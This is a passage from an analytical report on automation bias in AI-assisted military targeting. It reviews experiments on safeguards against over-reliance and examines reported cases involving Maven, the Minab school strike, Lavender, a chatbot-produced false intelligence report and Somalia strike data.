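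On the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first gave the right verdict, against 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the assessment. This gap shows how much harm the wrong advice did, but not that judging first prevents it, because those who judged first had not yet seen the advice. After they saw it, only 43.2 per cent were right, against 34.2 per cent in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's assessment outright, while many more shifted to a "medium" probability of guilt.

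Advice also helped when it was right. Of the people who had seen the AI's assessment, 63.2 per cent got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1 per cent of those judging alone.

A nutrition experiment with 199 people, which Romeo and Conti also review, was more encouraging. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal. To make them think, the researchers had them decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation or the AI's uncertainty did, though Agudo and colleagues note that none eliminated it. Participants also liked and trusted these designs less, so a military that adopts them should expect operators to complain.

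The results from medicine are mixed. When radiologists and cardiologists saw the AI's opinion first, their overall accuracy improved, but its wrong opinions influenced them more. When they decided first, some clung to their own view after the AI disagreed, and others trusted the AI too much after it agreed.

### Warnings, checking and explanations

Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review found that automation bias also occurs in single tasks, although researchers had once thought of it mainly as a problem of multitasking. The review linked the bias to how hard the system's output is to verify. It also found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate targeting system could therefore leave its operators worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

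If people over-rely on advice because it is hard to check, making it easier to check should help, but there is little direct evidence for this. In a maze-solving experiment with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, apparently when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. In another experiment, 93 people chose job candidates using an AI dashboard, and those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. A dashboard that combined everything into a single matching score led people to check less, although their decisions were no worse. For a target list, this favours showing each piece of evidence behind a ranking separately, with a quick way to open it.

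In the same dashboard experiment, stressing participants' responsibility did not lead them to check more. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an older study in which accountability did reduce both kinds of error, but only when people had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Proposals to make a named person answer for each strike may therefore not reduce these errors if they only require a signature.

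A simpler measure is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify invented tissue samples by colour. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about the ten of one kind. Students misclassified 13 per cent of those ten if they had read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20 per cent if they had read that 80 per cent were correct, and 29 per cent if they had read neither. Only the difference between 13 and 29 per cent was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The warning did not make students less accurate on the samples where the AI was right.

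In a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, a general warning about AI errors gave people some protection, but those who had the AI's help still made more mistakes than those who classified the samples without it.

In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy came closest to guessing its error rate (22 per cent, against an actual 17), yet they made the most mistakes. This suggests that accuracy figures alone are not enough to calibrate trust. An operator who knows how often a system errs still does not know which recommendation to doubt. A probability attached to each target, as Shaw proposes, might show this, provided that it is accurate and drops when the system is about to be wrong.

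The evidence on explanations is mostly discouraging. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions. In a chemotherapy-prescribing task, none of four explanation formats significantly helped people spot wrong recommendations. Complicated explanations added to mental load in a hiring experiment with 1,403 people. In an experiment with 220 psychiatrists, the most simplistic explanations misled participants most. Feedback meant to calibrate trust also failed to help 160 students who managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser, a task closer to military work. Listing the reasons for a "hostile" label is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the operator has to do something with the list.

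### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues at Delft University of Technology distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence available to them from people who see it and follow the system anyway. The second group concerns them most, and they propose two tools that make agreeing with the system take more effort.

A reflection machine is software that shows the user questions about a recommendation before she acts on it. The questions might cover why the system chose this building, what else could explain the data, and what the system may have overlooked. The software gives no verdict of its own, which the authors think makes people less likely to defer to it.

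A defeater is a reason to doubt the system's advice, displayed alongside that advice. An "undercutting" defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, and a "rebutting" one presents evidence for a different conclusion. In the invented warehouse case, a rebutting defeater would put the video of families carrying bedding next to the ammunition-store label. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias. But an undercutting defeater would be more useful to the officer whose files all draw on an outdated map, because it could show her that the map predates the refugees' arrival.

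Defeaters work only when the system has the information that should raise doubt. If nobody recorded the map's date, no warning appears. An officer used to seeing warnings may take the absence of one as reassurance, which would be a new cause of errors of omission.

The Delft paper argues for both tools but reports no experiment with either. (Buijsman also co-wrote the original proposal for defeaters.) It cites one 2025 study as suggesting that prompts to reflect can strengthen critical thinking. The closest test of the idea is probably the nutrition experiment, which also worked by making people think before they agreed. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters could overload operators, and that operators could start clicking through compulsory questions out of habit, as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "P". They suggest varied follow-up questions based on what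 the user wrote, but these would take even more time.

### What the safeguards cost

Any safeguard that makes people less likely to accept wrong advice may also make them reject some correct advice. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time, and a safeguard cuts acceptance of its wrong advice from 18 to 8 per cent, roughly the gap between the public and the cadets. In 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and operators accept five fewer of these with the safeguard. If they also reject five more of the 950 correct recommendations, the safeguard causes as many mistakes as it prevents.

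Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. When a force plans a strike on a building, rejecting a correct recommendation often only delays the strike, while accepting a wrong one can kill the people inside. But an air-defence crew that rejects a correct warning may be hit by the missile. Few of these experiments measured both kinds of mistake well enough to show how a given safeguard would affect each.

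These measures also take time, which is shortest where the risk of over-reliance is greatest. In an experiment with 40 people that Romeo and Conti review, those with less time for the final decision relied more on the AI's suggestion, while a longer look before the suggestion appeared made people trust their own judgment more. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines do not suit decisions that people must make within seconds. An officer reviewing a target list hours before a strike could record her own assessment before opening the software's. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and could not have done much of this. For such crews, the checking has to happen earlier, in the software's criteria, the firing rules and the training.

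## Targeting systems in use: Gaza, Iran and Somalia

Officers who plan strikes on buildings usually have more time than a Patriot crew. In the US military, they do much of this planning in the Maven Smart System, software made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme of the 2010s that used AI to search drone video.

### How Maven produces a target list

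According to Air Force Times, Maven puts satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals into a single interface. Computer-vision models detect objects in the images. The system cross-references classified databases with public sources to suggest targets. It then helps staff rank the targets and choose weapons, and later helps assess the damage. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

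Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes what people do in the targeting process. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Specialists match targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target.

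Data bias mainly arises when staff build the database. If a school is still listed as a barracks, it is left off the no-strike list, and everyone who later uses the database relies on the same mistake. Automation bias can arise later, for example when an analyst accepts the label "military vehicle" although the image shows a farm truck, or when a commander treats the absence of an alarm as clearance to strike.

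*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the target list beforehand, so the first day's rate of about one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long an officer had for each. But former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence.

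Accounts differ on how much of the list came from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which Palantir had built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mostly helps people use Maven's other parts.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, relying on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, marked Palestinians as suspected militants and that human approval was often a rubber stamp. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats the two best-known figures, that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target and that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

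The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides accept that the tool existed but dispute how officers used it.

Even if the magazine's account is right, automation bias may not be the best explanation. Its sources said the army had checked a sample, found the system about 90 per cent accurate, and then expected officers to treat its output much like an order. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds because of that expectation may know full well that the software makes mistakes. Kahn and her co-authors read a later Washington Post account as pointing to thresholds that commanders had set. If commanders decided how much doubt, or how many civilian deaths, they would accept, then teaching junior officers to be sceptical would change little.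 The commanders would have to set stricter thresholds and allow more time for each check.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to an Associated Press reconstruction published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths (Human Rights Watch, 2026). O'Connor gives a toll of 156, including 120 children.

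The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. The known facts therefore come from public images and records, and from officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously.

Satellite images are the firmest evidence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes images from 2013 in which the school and a Revolutionary Guard base form one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The school also had its own website.

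The rest is reported rather than officially confirmed. CENTCOM officers set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites. According to Just Security, the officers reportedly did not check the data against current images or intelligence. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database, which dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

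The Decoder also cites a report that the military's imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence. Newer imagery alone might not have saved the school, because someone would still have had to compare it with the database entry and doubt the entry.

Maven's role in the strike is not public. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled the target list. They say the base was probably on a list that US staff had built up over decades, whereas the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

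Defense One argues that speed was to blame because Maven let officers select targets faster than they could validate them. It infers this from the outcome, and Albergotti's account better explains how the school got onto the target list. The two explanations could both be true, though, since a fast campaign leaves less time to find an old mistake. O'Connor mentions media reports that also blamed over-reliance on AI, but the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the strike unclear.

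Training alone would not have fixed this. The reviewers were in nearly the same position as the officer in the warehouse example whose files all drew on one outdated map. A better-trained reviewer might have searched the web for the site or asked for "target vetting", an optional check on the underlying intelligence under US doctrine. But training could not have given her access to a note in a tool that did not feed her database. The military needed to connect its databases, require vetting and employ enough people to do it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it.

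The Pentagon had also removed an organisational check. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for staff to map where civilians were in real time before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Nobody can test that claim, but mapping civilians could have exposed a wrong entry for a school.

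### The Chinese ship

A near miss from the same war fits automation bias more closely. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes an intelligence report that circulated that spring and identified a Chinese ship's cargo in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme.

According to CNN reporting summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

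Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN cited four people familiar with the episode, two of whom described the boarding preparations. One called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CENTCOM did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

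The analyst evidently relied too much on the chatbot. This was automation bias in the strict sense only if the manifest or the intercepts contradicted the chatbot's answer, which is unclear from the published accounts. The officers who received the report made a different mistake by trusting its familiar format, and they may not have known that AI had produced the contents. They would not have seen a confidence score or warning on the analyst's screen unless the analyst had copied it into the report.

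Checking the original intelligence was the safeguard that worked, but it happened very late. If every report had to identify its AI-generated findings and link to the evidence behind them, readers could make that check before aircraft launch. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information.

### Somalia

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that question with older data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, US forces introduced Maven's computer vision at an airbase in Somalia that month.

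Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives these results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise in that average to 0.52. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be chance, because the earlier share, one in seven of 64 strikes, amounts to only about nine strikes.

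Looser rules are a strong rival explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that they would not hurt civilians. This change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without AI. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the "after" group probably includes strikes that Maven did not support. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role across many cases is "nigh impossible".

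The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven increased civilian deaths. It is stronger evidence against the claim that AI targeting had already made strikes safer, because the figures show no such improvement. Maven could still have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal judgment was about who was inside. The alert may have made the vehicle look more suspicious than it was.

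### Using AI to check the intelligence

CENTCOM has changed its procedures since Minab, Bloomberg reported on 22 September 2026. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, staff now do more to review and update planned targets before anyone authorises a strike, and use more public information about civilian activity nearby. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

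A check of this kind might well have caught the error at Minab, where the school's website contradicted the database. It resembles the rebutting defeaters (displays of contrary evidence) that Jovchevski and colleagues propose. Software can also repeat the comparison for thousands of targets without fatigue.

Whether an AI check on a target list reduces over-reliance depends on what analysts do when it doesn't flag a target. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 mistakes, and analysts working alone catch ten. If the check catches 16, only four remain, even if the analysts stop examining unflagged targets. But if the check relies on the same outdated records as the list and catches only four, analysts who stop examining unflagged targets will miss the other 16, six more than they would have missed alone. They would then be over-relying on the check instead of the list.

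If the better check also flagged 5 per cent of the 980 correct targets, analysts would see 49 false alarms alongside 16 real ones, and might start dismissing every alert.

Independent data matters more here than a second AI model. Public sources are independent of the military's database, but they cover some places much better than others. A check against them may flag a school with a website but miss a village clinic or a family's house, so it could introduce its own data bias.

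Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless a person updates a flagged entry, the next planner starts with the same mistake. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence will lead to deadly errors. CENTCOM made several changes at once, as happened with the Patriot repairs, so a fall in errors would not show which change had helped.

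### What outsiders cannot see

Secrecy limits all of this evidence. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and eight months later the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Journalists also hear mainly about disasters and near misses. They do not know how many of the 13,000 targets in Iran reviewers questioned or removed, or how often they wrongly rejected one, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate for the people or the software.

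Operators' reasoning is the least visible part of these strikes. The West Point experiment recorded participants' judgments before they saw the software's advice, but outsiders usually have no such record for a real strike. An officer who approved a wrong target may have trusted the software, followed an order, run out of time or had no contrary evidence. Records of how long the officer took, which files she opened and how often she refused recommendations would help investigators tell these explanations apart.
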